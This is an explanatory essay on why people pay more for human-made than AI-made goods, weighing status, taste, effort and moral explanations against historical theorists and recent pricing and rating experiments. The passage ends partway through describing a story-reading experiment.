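# Status, taste and the premium for human-made goods: judging why people resist automation

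## The human-made premium and the rival explanations for it

The human-made premium is how much more people will pay for the same object when they believe that a person, not a machine, made it. For example, a shop might tell half its customers that a poet wrote the haiku on a mug and the other half that an AI system wrote it, changing nothing else. If the first group would pay up to £9 on average and the second up to £6, the premium would be £3. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a similar experiment to auction poetry mugs and artworks to a general online sample, in which some bidders would learn that the work was a person's and others that it was an AI's.

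That £3 matters to economic forecasts. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, spending and jobs will shift towards a "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what people buy. This sector includes teachers, nurses, tailors and live performers. Other people go further than paying more and want to keep machines out of certain kinds of work altogether.

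Many people suspect that both groups are really defending their rank. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* recounts Thorstein Veblen's view that people prefer a hand-wrought spoon to an indistinguishable machine-made one mainly because the handmade one demonstrates wealth. *Dream machine* (2026) describes "human-generated" as "the ultimate status signal in the algorithmic age". This is an assertion rather than a finding, and it may be wrong or true only of some buyers and objects.

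### From two prices to a premium

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would still buy. Writing W for its average across buyers:

premium = W(human label) − W(machine label)

Both terms must concern the same object, which is hard to arrange. A poet's haiku and an AI's haiku are different poems, and buyers may simply like one more. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) avoids this problem by showing the same short stories under different author lines, but this deceives some readers. The plan for *Valuing AI Art* avoids deception by pairing human and AI works that earlier respondents priced about equally without knowing the source, though the works themselves may still differ.

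A third way is to let the works differ and subtract the price difference that exists without labels. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, sold computer games to players. Games that an AI had designed on its own fetched 6.8 cents more than games that people had designed when players did not know which was which, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The label's effect is the change in this gap, 0.8 cents in favour of the human designers, which Conlon and Schwardmann could not distinguish from zero. The 6.0-cent gap alone would wrongly suggest a distaste for human work, because the AI's games fetched more even without labels.

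People made the "human" games in that market by instructing an AI coding agent. Similarly, a factory makes the haiku mug whether a person or an AI wrote the poem. "Human-made" usually refers to one stage of production, so a premium for a poem written by a person is not evidence of a premium for a mug made by hand.

A preference for human-made work doesn't always mean that people will pay more for it. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but the figure doesn't show how much more, and respondents had no money at stake. In *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, Abel and Johnson (2025) report that readers rated a story lower when it carried an AI label but paid just as much for it.

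### What the unlabelled price adds

Two labelled prices give the size of the gap but not its source. Buyers might be drawn to the poet or put off by the machine. To tell these apart, the shop needs a third group of customers who see the mug with no word about its author. The AI discount is the fall in price, or in rating, when a work carries an AI label, compared with the same work unlabelled. The premium then splits into two parts:

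premium = [W(human label) − W(no label)] + [W(no label) − W(machine label)]

The first bracket is the gain from the human label, and the second is the AI discount. If the unlabelled mug sells for £9, the whole £3 is an AI discount, and the poet's name adds nothing to what buyers would already pay. If it sells for £6, there is no discount and the human label adds the full £3. If it sells for £8, the discount is £2 and the gain is £1.

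The difference matters to sellers. In the first case, a poet gains nothing by advertising that the work is human, while a firm using AI loses £3 a mug if the law requires it to disclose its AI use. In the second, disclosure costs the firm nothing, and the poet should label the work as human.

Published results support both a premium for human work and a discount for AI work. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) found that people thought better of advertising copy when they learned that a human expert had written it, but learning that AI had written copy did not lower their opinion of it. The evidence from music looks more like a discount. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports that listeners enjoy AI-generated songs, and even prefer them, until they learn the source.

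Some of this disagreement may come from the baseline itself, because a buyer who sees no label can still guess. Suppose customers care about the poem's origin exactly as before, and price an unlabelled mug according to the chance, p, that a person wrote the haiku:

W(no label) = p × £9 + (1 − p) × £6

Conlon and Schwardmann's uninformed players put the chance of a human designer at about 59%, whichever kind of game they were looking at. At that figure, the unlabelled mug sells for £7.77, which gives a discount of £1.77 and a gain of £1.23. If AI poetry spread until customers thought only one unlabelled haiku in five was human, the price would drop to £6.60, the discount would shrink to 60p and the gain would grow to £2.40, even though customers' preferences and the £3 premium had not changed. So a split measured in 2023 and one measured in 2026 are not directly comparable unless the researchers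 also asked people what they assumed about who made the unlabelled goods.

The guessing model implies that the unlabelled price lies between the other two, but it doesn't always. On a seven-point scale, Todasco and Cesare's readers gave the story 4.72 with a human author, 4.52 with an AI author and 4.37 with none. These differences are small enough to be chance. But leaving out the author line also removes the sense that the story has an author, which might itself lower the rating. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Viewers' early brain response to a face was larger when there was a label, with no clear difference between "human" and "AI". The paper also notes that rules such as the EU AI Act require disclosure only of synthetic content. People who know of such a rule may well take a missing label as a sign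 of human work, in which case the unlabelled condition is not neutral.

### Seven reasons for the same £3

Most explanations of the premium predict that it is positive, so finding a positive premium does little to show which explanation is right. They differ in how they predict the £3 will change under different conditions, and the table gives one such prediction for each. The last two rows are mainly about opposition to automation, though either motive can also affect what a person buys.

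| Explanation | Why human origin matters | Prediction the others do not make |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about quality | Buyers expect a person to do the job better | The premium turns negative for goods that buyers think machines make better |
| Valued effort or affection | Buyers prize the labour or care behind the object | Of two human-made mugs, equally good and equally rare, the one that took more work or love fetches more |
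| Exclusivity | Buyers enjoy having what others want and cannot have | Even for an anonymous buyer, the premium grows when others must go without |
| Display to others | Buyers want others to see their rank | The premium shrinks when nobody else will learn who made the mug |
| Class taste | Upbringing and schooling have taught buyers to find machine work vulgar | At equal income, the premium rises with cultural capital, even in private |
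| Protection of income or professional standing | Workers stand to lose pay or rank | The same person resists AI in their own trade and accepts it in other people's |
| Moral objection | People think the use of a machine is wrong in itself | The objection survives the assumption that every harm it cites has gone |

A status signal is a choice that shows others one's rank, and that people of lower rank find too expensive or difficult to copy. A £3 premium on a mug is a weak signal, since almost anyone can afford £3. The choice of mug could still signal rank if it were hard to know which poets are worth having on one. That kind of knowledge is part of cultural capital, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the knowledge, manners and tastes that mark a person's class. Cultural capital need not involve showing off. Someone brought up to dislike machine-made verse will dislike it even when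 alone, which is why class taste and display have separate rows.

When people say "it's all about status", they therefore conflate at least four explanations in the table: exclusivity, display, class taste and professional standing. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Imas reports that in experiments with Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random subset of others would be excluded from getting it. The buyers were anonymous, so they had no one to impress. The result supports exclusivity but doesn't show whether anyone pays more for human work in order to be seen with it.

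Explanations unrelated to rank are serious competitors. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds that psychologists' accounts of the premium converge on effort, an authentic connection to a maker, and the experience and agency that people attribute to a human mind. Beliefs about quality clearly matter for some goods. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* describes research in which people offered spectacles at equal cost preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform, but human-made frames. A general dislike of machines would not produce that pattern. Beliefs about quality explain the choice of lenses well, but the preference for human-made frames needs another explanation.

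The explanations in every row are hard to separate because a label changes several beliefs at once. Readers in Todasco and Cesare's experiment guessed that the same 200-word story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labelled as AI-written. They may also have assumed that the human's story was rarer, or that its author needed the money. To isolate one explanation, a researcher has to change one of those beliefs and hold the others constant. A single buyer can also have several reasons at once, so evidence that buyers value effort does not rule out display as a motive.

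### Paying more and wanting automation stopped

A buyer's preference concerns what that buyer gets, so a shop can satisfy it by stocking both mugs and labelling them honestly. The preference also has a limit, which the premium measures. If the poet's mug costs £12 and the AI's costs £5, a customer who would pay only £3 extra for the poet's will buy the AI's, and so help to automate human work despite preferring it.

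Opposition to automation concerns what other people may make, sell or buy. Honest labels do not satisfy an opponent who objects to machine-made mugs being sold at all. Removing them from sale would also hurt customers who would have chosen the cheaper mug, so the opposition needs a justification that a private taste for human-made goods does not.

A person can prefer human-made goods without opposing automation, or oppose automation without that preference. A collector may pay ten times the price for hand-thrown pots and not object to factories, while a union official may campaign against automation at work and fill the house with machine-made goods. So a large premium would not show that the public wants automation stopped, and Conlon and Schwardmann's failure to find one does not show that their players would be content to see game designers replaced.

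Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 people in the United States about opposition to automation in 940 occupations, without asking them to choose between two products at two prices. Respondents accepted automation for about 30% of the occupations, and for 58% when asked to imagine AI that was cheaper and more efficient than a human, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. The increase suggests that much of the resistance was about performance. In the abstract reprinted in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Friis and Riley distinguish performance-based concerns, which fade as the technology improves, from principle-based objections, which persist however capable it becomes.

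Persistent objections come in at least two kinds, moral conviction and status-guarding. A moral conviction is a belief that something is wrong in itself, whatever its costs and benefits. People who hold one usually show consequence insensitivity, which means they would still object if the harms they cite were gone. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports this of most participants who opposed AI, though these opponents were a minority of the sample. Status-guarding is opposition to a change because it would lower the rank of one's own group, skill or taste. It can also outlast any improvement in the machine, and may well grow as the machine improves, since a better machine is a bigger threat to the expert.

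*Consumers outnumber producers* (Seth's Blog, 2026) describes a copywriter who thinks it is never right to let an AI do the writing but uses AI to retouch photographs. This inconsistency might be a sign of status-guarding, though the copywriter may just know more about what goes wrong in copywriting than in photo retouching. The post also mentions doctors who discourage patients from looking up their symptoms online, both because it can lead to bad outcomes and because it undermines the doctors' authority. Their interest in protecting that authority doesn't show that they are wrong about the outcomes, so the objection still has to be judged on its merits even if a status motive is proven.

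Preference for human-made goods and opposition to machine-made ones can still come from the same motive. In Chicago Booth Review's *The Danger of Resentment and Social Exclusion* (2023), Imas argues that the pleasure of having what others want and cannot have also contributes to support for policies that exclude people, such as restrictions on immigration. A similar motive might drive both collectors of hand-thrown pots and campaigners against machine-made ones. To show this, a researcher would have to measure both attitudes in the same people and find that their motive for buying handmade goods also predicts their opposition to machine-made ones.

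## How hand-made goods became a mark of class and taste

The moral case for handwork came before the suspicion that people valued it as a sign of rank. In a chapter from the 1850s, abridged in Church Life Journal's *The Nature of Gothic and Modern Oblivion*, the English art critic John Ruskin defended rough work for the worker's sake rather than the buyer's pleasure. He argued that workers can learn to carve a given line with perfect precision, but that they hesitate and usually make a mistake when asked to think of a better one. Employers must therefore choose between precision and a worker who thinks. For this reason, Ruskin saw the ugly goblins on a medieval cathedral as signs of a free sculptor and the flawless mouldings in an English sitting room as signs of slavery.

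Ruskin argued in *The Nature of Gothic* that buyers have a duty to give up any cheapness or beauty that depends on degrading the worker. He told them never to encourage the making of unnecessary things that leave the worker nothing to invent. His example was glass beads, made by men who sat all day chopping glass rods into small pieces, their hands constantly trembling. He thought any young lady who bought the beads was "engaged in the slave-trade". Ruskin objected to labour without thought, with or without a machine, and these men worked by hand, so a "handmade" label would not have satisfied him.

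The designer and socialist William Morris drew political conclusions from the same idea. *The Revival of Handicraft* (1888) called machine production an evil as a condition of life, but indispensable for the time being as a way to force better conditions. Morris did not want to abolish machines. In *Art and its Producers* (1888), he wanted to give them some of the work that people then did by hand, and give people some of the work that machines did. He even thought tending an automatic machine was better for workers than being one part of a human production line. He said he was pleading for people's lives, not for a little more beauty in the world.

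### Veblen's spoons

The economist Thorstein Veblen had a less flattering explanation of why people wanted handmade things. Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), compared a hand-wrought silver spoon, worth ten to twenty dollars, with a machine-made aluminium one worth ten to twenty cents. The cheap spoon is at least as good for eating with. The natural reply is that the silver spoon is more beautiful, and Veblen gave three reasons to doubt that beauty explains the difference in value:

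1. Silver costs about a hundred times as much as the cheaper metal without being much more beautiful.
2. If a close inspection revealed that the "hand-wrought" spoon was a clever imitation, its value to the owner, including the pleasure of looking at it, would drop at once by 80 or 90 per cent.
3. A machine-made spoon that looks almost exactly like the expensive one gains hardly any value from the resemblance, as long as it is cheap and no novelty.

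Veblen inferred that what people experience as a sense of beauty is largely a sense of costliness.

The first step compares two metals, so the hundredfold price gap is mostly about silver and doesn't show what buyers would pay for handwork alone. The 80 or 90 per cent in the second step is Veblen's guess, as he ran no experiment. Even if the guess is right, it shows only that the owner's belief about the spoon matters more than its appearance, not that the important belief is about cost. An owner who discovers that the spoon is a fake also loses the thought of a silversmith at work, which is what Ruskin would have minded.

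Veblen is more persuasive on flaws. By 1899 machine-made goods were usually more exact than handmade ones, yet well-bred people preferred the small irregularities of handwork. Veblen argued that they did so because hand labour is a more wasteful way to make things, so its marks show that the owner can afford waste. He added that the irregularity has to stay within limits, because an object looks cheap if it is so irregular that it seems bungled or so regular that it seems machine-made. Ruskin's theory doesn't account for the upper limit, since even a badly bungled carving can be the work of a free mind. Veblen also thought that Ruskin and Morris could not have developed their taste for the imperfect until the more perfect goods cost less than the imperfect ones.

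Makers sometimes defend irregularity on practical grounds. The Guild of St George describes a knife-maker, Mitchell, who works by hand and eye because he believes this produces a more efficient knife than mechanical measurement. If he is right, his irregular knives are better tools, and his customers may be paying for that. They could check by comparing how knives cut without knowing who made them.

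Veblen's most pointed example was Morris's own Kelmscott Press, which from 1891 printed books by hand on handmade paper. He mocked its obsolete spelling, black-letter type and limp vellum bindings fitted with thongs. He said these books cost more than ordinary ones and were harder to use, and that the limited editions in effect guaranteed they were scarce. The press's prices fit this description. The William Morris Society's *The Ideal Book* records that *News from Nowhere*, Morris's novel about a future without capitalism, sold for two guineas on paper (300 copies) and ten guineas on vellum (ten copies). Buyers had taken all 486 copies of the Kelmscott Chaucer before it went to print.

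Morris himself intended his books to be beautiful and "easy to read". He chose a hand press because he expected only friends to be interested, and it was the economical choice for such short runs. *News from Nowhere* had already appeared as a serial in a socialist newspaper, so people could read it without paying two guineas. This does not refute Veblen's claim that people of cultivated taste would accept a beautiful book only if it was also expensive and inconvenient. Veblen did not accuse Morris or his customers of snobbery, and he allowed that book-lovers sincerely think such books more beautiful and are often right.

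Ruskin and Morris were mostly concerned with the person who makes an object, while Veblen was mostly concerned with the person who buys it. If chopping glass rods ruins a worker's life, it does so whatever the buyer's motives, and Veblen offered no argument against that. He said he was discussing only the economic effects of Ruskin and Morris's teaching.

But Veblen's argument does weaken Ruskin's remedy, which relies on buyers. If buyers reward the look of handwork, manufacturers can supply it without improving anybody's work. Morris saw much of this. In 1888 he noticed a growing "fashion" for handmade goods, even quite plain ones, and wrote that the handicraft movement was, on the surface, contemptible beside the scale of commerce. He thought workers were too poor to buy good things and spent much of their labour making luxuries that the rich did not need. So he did not expect better choices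 by buyers to rescue craftsmanship, and thought that would take a different kind of society.

### Why cheap copies ruin a signal

Veblen described what people honour but said less about why everyone else doesn't buy the same things. Economists later explained this, most famously Michael Spence, who in 1973 modelled schooling as a signal to employers. A status signal can work only if it is easier to acquire for people who have the rank than for those who want to seem to have it.

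Suppose a handmade table costs $400 more than an ordinary one that is just as useful. To pay the extra $400, a rich buyer might go without a weekend away, while a poor buyer might fall behind on the rent. If being thought rich is worth 100 points to each of them, and the sacrifice is 40 points for the rich buyer and 160 for the poor one, the rich buyer gains 60 points overall by buying the table. The poor buyer would lose 60 and so doesn't buy it. Visitors who see the table can therefore conclude that its owner is rich, which is why owning it raises the owner's standing.

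The signal works when

sacrifice for the rich < gain in standing < sacrifice for the poor

In this example, each dollar spent lowers the rich buyer's utility by 0.1 and the poor buyer's by 0.4. If those rates stay constant, the handmade table separates the two groups at any extra price between $250 and $1,000. Below $250 the poor buyer will want one too, and above $1,000 even the rich buyer will not.

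Now suppose a factory starts selling a copy for $20 more than the ordinary table, and visitors can't tell it from the original. The extra $20 is worth 2 to the rich buyer and 8 to the poor buyer, so both want the copy. Assume one person in five is rich. Once everyone has a table that looks handmade, a visitor can infer only a one-in-five chance that the owner is rich, and the gain in standing falls from 100 to 20.

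| What the buyer gets | Rich buyer | Poor buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade table, before there are copies | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 160 = −60 |
| Copy, when it first appears | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 8 = 92 |
| Copy, once everyone has one | 20 − 2 = 18 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Handmade table, once everyone has a copy | 20 − 40 = −20 | 20 − 160 = −140 |

At that point nobody who cares only about display will buy the handmade table. The rich will look for another signal or for a way to prove that theirs is the original, as they have with mechanical watches and certificates of origin. If some buyers still pay $400 extra when no proof is available and visitors can't see the difference, they must be paying for something other than display.

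This model explains why a signal has to be expensive but not why it has to be made by humans. A table covered in gold leaf by a robot would sort buyers equally well if it were expensive enough. Human labour may be a convenient choice because wages stay high while machines get cheaper, but that is an additional assumption.

Unlike the model's buyers, Veblen's mostly don't calculate. He thought people first looked down on cheap things as evidence of poverty, then came to find the things themselves unworthy. They then feel better for eating with hand-wrought silver even "in the privacy of our own household". So if people still pay more for hand-made goods when nobody is watching, that counts against display as their present motive, but not against Veblen's account of where the taste came from.

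### Schooling instead of money

Veblen noted briefly that it takes training to appreciate the right kind of roughness. Bourdieu (1984), in *Distinction*, made that training central to his theory of taste. He argued that a work of art has meaning only for someone who has learned the code for reading it. Someone who knows the code for pottery, for example, may recognise a style of firing in an uneven glaze that others see as a fault. People who learned such codes at home as children use them without effort and tend to believe they were born with good taste. Bourdieu wrote that taste "classifies the classifier", meaning that people's judgements of objects also mark their own social position.

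Taste meets the same condition for a working signal, except that it takes years of exposure instead of money. A child of musicians picks up chamber music with little effort, whereas an adult who starts from nothing needs years and may still seem to have learned it from a book. Cheap copies do less harm to this kind of signal, because someone who buys a factory-made copy of an uneven pot still can't buy the ability to talk about it.

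Bourdieu's evidence came from a questionnaire that 1,217 people in France answered in 1963 and 1967–68. In one part, an interviewer read out the titles of sixteen pieces of music and asked who had composed each. Among people with only a primary or basic vocational certificate, 67% could name no more than two of the composers, compared with 7% of those with a university degree or better. No manual or clerical worker named twelve or more, but 52% of teachers and artists did.

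Respondents also picked their three favourite works from a list. Their choices are the better test of whether taste follows money, because some of Bourdieu's groups had more money than schooling and others the reverse.

| Group | Chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* | Chose Strauss's *Blue Danube* |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and commercial employers | 4% | 21.5% |
| Secondary teachers | 31.5% | 4% |
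| University teachers and artists | 33.5% | 0% |

The employers were generally richer than the schoolteachers, but their musical taste was much less highbrow. Veblen's theory does not predict this, at least if the relevant waste is of money. Bourdieu's does, because he distinguished the total of a person's economic and cultural capital from the balance between the two. Prieur, Rosenlund and Skjott-Larsen, in *Cultural capital today*, describe these as the two main dimensions of his theory. The employers and the teachers both belonged to Bourdieu's upper class, but they had different kinds of capital.

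The survey is weaker evidence about what purpose the taste serves. Bourdieu acknowledged that the composer quiz was very like a school exercise, so it is unsurprising that people with more schooling did better. A teacher may love Bach from long familiarity and gain no status from it. The music questions also had nothing to do with handmade goods. Bourdieu comes closest to that subject when he contrasts cooking in a casserole, without counting time or money, with cooking quickly and cheaply in a pressure cooker. Applying his theory to machine-made work extends it beyond these findings.

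### Omnivores and craft consumers

Later research suggested that the upper class could listen to Bach without looking down on everything else. In the 1990s the sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern compared American surveys from 1982 and 1992. Over that decade, people whose favourite music was classical or opera came to like more kinds of popular music, and by 1992 they liked more kinds than other people did. Peterson and Kern described this as a shift from the snob to the "omnivore".

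This could mean that taste no longer marks class, or that it marks class less obviously. Omnivores may be just as choosy as snobs, but about which country singers they admire and how they talk about them. A survey that only measures whether people like country music would miss this. In *Distinction in China*, Li argues for the second reading, based on a random-sample survey of 1,048 people and 21 interviews about music in China's most developed megacities. Foreign music has become a form of cultural capital there, and people use popular culture to draw distinctions in new ways.

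The omnivore findings weaken the prediction that educated people will reject whatever a machine makes. Educated people may well enjoy some of it and look down on those who can't tell the good from the bad. But in a small set of interviews in Pennsylvania in the 1990s, the consumer researcher Douglas Holt found that people with high cultural capital preferred artisanal goods to mass-produced ones and valued them as authentic. The findings are compatible because a person can have broad taste in music and narrow taste in furniture.

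In *The Craft Consumer* (2005), the sociologist Colin Campbell described another group, people who use mass-produced goods as raw material for things they design and make for themselves, such as a meal, a garden or a room. He thought they were likely to be well off and well educated, but that they did this mainly to express themselves. If so, a taste for craft could be concentrated in one class without anyone using it to show rank. Craft consumers also have no objection to factory-made tiles or flour. They want to do some of the making themselves, so paying a stranger to do it by hand would not satisfy them.

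### Benjamin's aura

In *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, an essay from the mid-1930s, the German critic Walter Benjamin explained the value of an original without appealing to social status or an audience. An original painting exists in one place and has a history, which includes its physical wear and the people who have owned it. Benjamin called the authority that this unique existence gives the work its "aura". A perfect reproduction looks the same but lacks that history. A photographic negative can yield any number of prints, so Benjamin thought it made no sense to ask which one was authentic.

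Aura explains the fall in value of Veblen's imitation spoon about as well as costliness does, since the owner had believed that a silversmith made it and then learned otherwise. An object with a history but no prestige, such as a grandmother's dented aluminium spoon, can separate the two explanations. If its owner would refuse to swap it for an identical one, even in secret, costliness can't be the reason. Most people probably would refuse, which suggests that Veblen's explanation is incomplete. But this example doesn't show how much of the premium for a stranger's handwork comes from aura, because an unknown silversmith doesn't matter to an owner the way a grandmother does.

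Benjamin saw some good in the loss of aura. He thought reproduction freed art from ritual and could give it a political use, and he saw film as the main example. So someone can accept his account of why originals feel different and still welcome copies.

Ruskin argued for scarcity without appealing to rank or exclusivity. In his lecture *The Accumulation and Distribution of Art*, he said that art ought not to become too cheap, because enjoying a great work takes attention, and seeing many equally good things wears attention out. This would be true even of someone alone on an island with ten thousand good pictures, who gains nothing from other people going without.

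### Predictions about machine-made culture

Veblen, Ruskin and Benjamin would disagree about a hand-painted copy of an AI-generated picture. The copy takes weeks of skilled labour, so on Veblen's theory it should be worth much more than a print of the same picture. Ruskin would have thought little of it, because he held in *The Stones of Venice* that the difference between the touch of someone inventing and that of someone obeying directions is often what separates great art from common art. On Benjamin's account, the copy has its own physical history from the day the painter finishes it. If buyers paid no more for the copy than for a print, that would be evidence against the view that they value human labour merely because it is expensive.

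Veblen's theory implies that once machines produce polished prose and pictures for almost nothing, polish should lose prestige and visible roughness should gain it. When machines can fake roughness just as cheaply, it should lose prestige too. Taste should change after costs do, so if cultivated people already preferred rough drafts to polished ones when polish was still expensive, something else explains that preference.

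Bourdieu's theory ties distaste for machine-made work to cultural capital rather than income. It therefore predicts that rich people with little cultural capital will mind such work less than poorer people with more of it, much as the employers chose the *Blue Danube* more often than the teachers did. Testing whether this holds for AI requires present-day surveys.

Aura gives people a reason to pay more for a particular object or occasion, such as a manuscript or a live concert, but not for a human-written poem that reaches every reader as an identical file or on a printed mug. Any premium for that poem would have to come from interest in the author rather than the uniqueness of the object.

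The usual objection to the status theories is that they can explain any taste after the fact. Veblen gave critics several grounds for this. He attributed both the splendour of churches and the deliberate discomfort of their fittings to conspicuous waste. He said that well-bred people prize irregularities that are neither too great nor too slight, but gave no way to measure either limit. He also said that his law of conspicuous waste determines which customs survive but rarely starts any, so it doesn't predict which new taste will appear next. Bourdieu's theory has a similar problem. He argued that researchers will not find class differences in broad categories such as "rice", which covers both rice pudding and curry, unless they build the social uses of the food into the categories from the start. That may be true, but it also lets researchers redraw the categories until a class difference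 turns up.

The objection is serious, but it doesn't defeat the theory. Natural selection is also a selective law, and biologists can test it by measuring a trait's advantage separately from its survival. Historians could similarly measure what a thing costs and who could copy it before looking at who admires it. Veblen came close to doing this with candles. He wrote that well-bred diners had come to find candlelight softer than gas or electric light, though nobody could have said so thirty years earlier, when candles were or had recently been the cheapest light available. The prices are recorded and don't depend on anybody's taste, so a historian could check whether the fashion followed them.

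The omnivores are a harder case because listening to country music on the radio costs almost nothing, so its popularity among educated Americans looks like a counterexample to Veblen. A defender can reply that these listeners show their status by spending time, rather than money, to learn which singers to like. That reply is justified only if someone has measured the time and found that outsiders need more of it. Similarly, if educated people reject AI pictures, a follower of Bourdieu can call it distinction, and if they embrace some of them, the same person can call it omnivorousness. To test the theory, researchers would have to predict one of these responses before asking anyone about the pictures.

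## Measuring what people will pay for human origin

The headline of East Carolina University's news item *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) could describe any of four measurements. The consumers might have scored the art on a scale, named a price they would never have to pay, named a price they might have to pay, or bid against each other for a real picture. Bidders have a reason to be careful that people giving scores don't, because they could end up paying too much for a picture. Unfortunately, researchers have collected far more scores than bids.

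### Ratings

In a typical rating experiment, researchers show people the same pictures, vary the labels at random and compare the average scores. Because the labels are random, any difference in scores must come from the labels or from luck. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche et al., 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants scored pictures higher when they thought a person had made them, although an AI had made them all, as The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art, but it's complicated* points out. The differences in liking and beauty were small.

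Later experiments mostly agree. De Rooij (2025) averaged their results in a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how people perceived a picture's sensory qualities (16 results from 6 studies) and on their emotions and evaluations (94 results from 27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on the knowledge and meaning they drew from the picture (49 results from 26 studies). In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes a recent study in which people judged texts more harshly when they believed an AI had written them, a bias that proved very hard to remove.

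The bias varies widely around the average. De Rooij found that it depended on the viewer's age, the style of art and the source of the images, and that much of the difference between studies remained unexplained. In PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, De Rooij compares these reactions to early anxieties about photography, which is now an established art form. If that comparison is right, ratings from 2023 may be a poor guide to how people will rate AI art in 2033.

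Ratings are good evidence that labels change how people see a work, but nobody can convert them into a premium. A buyer who scores the AI's haiku half a point lower might pay £3 less for the mug, or the same amount. People may also use the scale differently depending on the maker. A 5 out of 7 could mean "good for a machine" under one label and "good for a poet" under the other, so people could give two works equal scores but be willing to pay different amounts for them.

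### Imagined prices and the 62% discount

Asking people what they would pay at least gives an answer in money, even though they won't be charged. In *Struggle Premium*, 51 of 70 people (72.9%), most of them students, said they would pay more for human-made work. This was a yes-or-no question, the crudest version of the method, and it counts someone who would add a penny the same as someone who would pay double.

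People often quote a more dramatic number, a 62% discount for AI art. It comes from the last of six experiments that researchers at Columbia University published in 2023. For this one, they made two paintings with the image generator Midjourney and told 527 participants that the paintings were for sale at a private gallery. The first painting carried either an artist's name or a note that an AI program had painted it "entirely of its own accord". The AI label lowered participants' estimates of the painting's monetary value by 62% and of the time it took to make by 77%.

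The 62% is a real result about perceived market value, but a poor guide to what people would pay. Nobody bought a painting, and the gallery was fictional. More importantly, participants estimated what a painting was worth, which can differ from what they would pay for it themselves. Someone who thinks a machine finished the picture in minutes may reasonably guess that galleries charge little for such things, however much they like it. The 77% fall in estimated working time suggests that some participants may have reasoned this way. In an earlier experiment the researchers did ask what participants would pay, but "assuming that you wanted this painting", so participants had to set aside any reluctance to own AI art.

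The same series showed a contrast effect between human and AI work. In three of the experiments, participants looked at two paintings in turn. The second painting was the same in both conditions and always had a human label. Participants rated it more highly if the first painting had an AI label than if the first also had a human one. In two of these experiments, participants rated creativity specifically, so the researchers concluded that AI art can make human artists look more creative.

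The size of the label effect depends on the experiment's design. In the first experiment, each participant scored 14 pictures with each label, and the AI label lowered scores on everything, even brightness. In the second, each participant saw only one kind of label or none, and many of those differences disappeared. People still judged AI-labelled pictures less skilful and less expensive than unlabelled ones.

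Showing both mugs to the same person is appropriate for predicting sales in a shop that displays the poet's mug beside the AI's, because the shop creates the same contrast. A researcher who wants to predict sales in a shop that sells only one of them should show each person only one mug.

### Why honesty pays in a random-price sale

An incentivised measure attaches real consequences to people's answers, so that overstating or understating costs them something. Simply charging buyers whatever price they name would not work, because they would name a low one. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a solution, which lets chance set the price. For the haiku mug, it could go like this:

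1. The buyer states the highest price they would pay.
2. A computer draws a price at random between £0 and £12.
3. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated maximum, the buyer gets the mug and pays the drawn price. Otherwise the buyer pays nothing and gets no mug.

The stated maximum decides whether the buyer gets the mug, but not how much they pay. Suppose the mug is worth £9 to a buyer who could state a maximum of £6, £9 or £11.

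| Price drawn | Says £6 | Says £9 (honest) | Says £11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | Buys, gains £5 | Buys, gains £5 | Buys, gains £5 |
| £7 | Misses out | Buys, gains £2 | Buys, gains £2 |
| £10 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Buys, loses £1 |
| Average gain over all possible draws | £3.00 | £3.38 | £3.21 |

A buyer can miss good deals by understating the most they would pay, or end up with bad ones by overstating it. Stating the true amount works at least as well whatever price is drawn, so the buyer's best answer doesn't depend on predicting the price or on their attitude to risk.

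Small lies cost buyers little, however. If a buyer misstates their value by e, and prices range from zero to R, the average loss is e² ÷ 2R. Exaggerating by £2 in this example costs 17p on average, and exaggerating by £1 costs only 4p. If prices range from zero to $1, as in one of the experiments below, exaggerating by 10 cents costs half a cent. Buyers who want to show the researchers that they support human artists can do so almost for free. The procedure makes large exaggerations expensive, but a premium of a few cents may not reflect what people would pay in a shop.

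It also matters whether researchers carry out the sale. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, used this procedure to find out how much of a $15 allowance 117 people would pay for access to their favourite of four anonymous AI models. They bid $6.70 on average. Karim never carried out the transactions, so he advises treating the bids as hypothetical or weakly incentivised. Even when a study describes the mechanism perfectly, the bids can be hypothetical if bidders don't believe they will have to pay.

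### A story that readers marked down and still paid for

At the start of 2025, Abel and Johnson knew of no earlier study that had measured how much money or time people would actually give up for creative work by AI. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) reports their own experiment. They had the AI model GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. In December 2024, they gave the story to 654 people in the United States, who first read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, while the rest were left to assume that Brown had.

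Abel and Johnson interrupted the story just as the professor began to answer a student's email. They asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing text for it. They then randomly selected either money or work and the amount required, as in the mug example.

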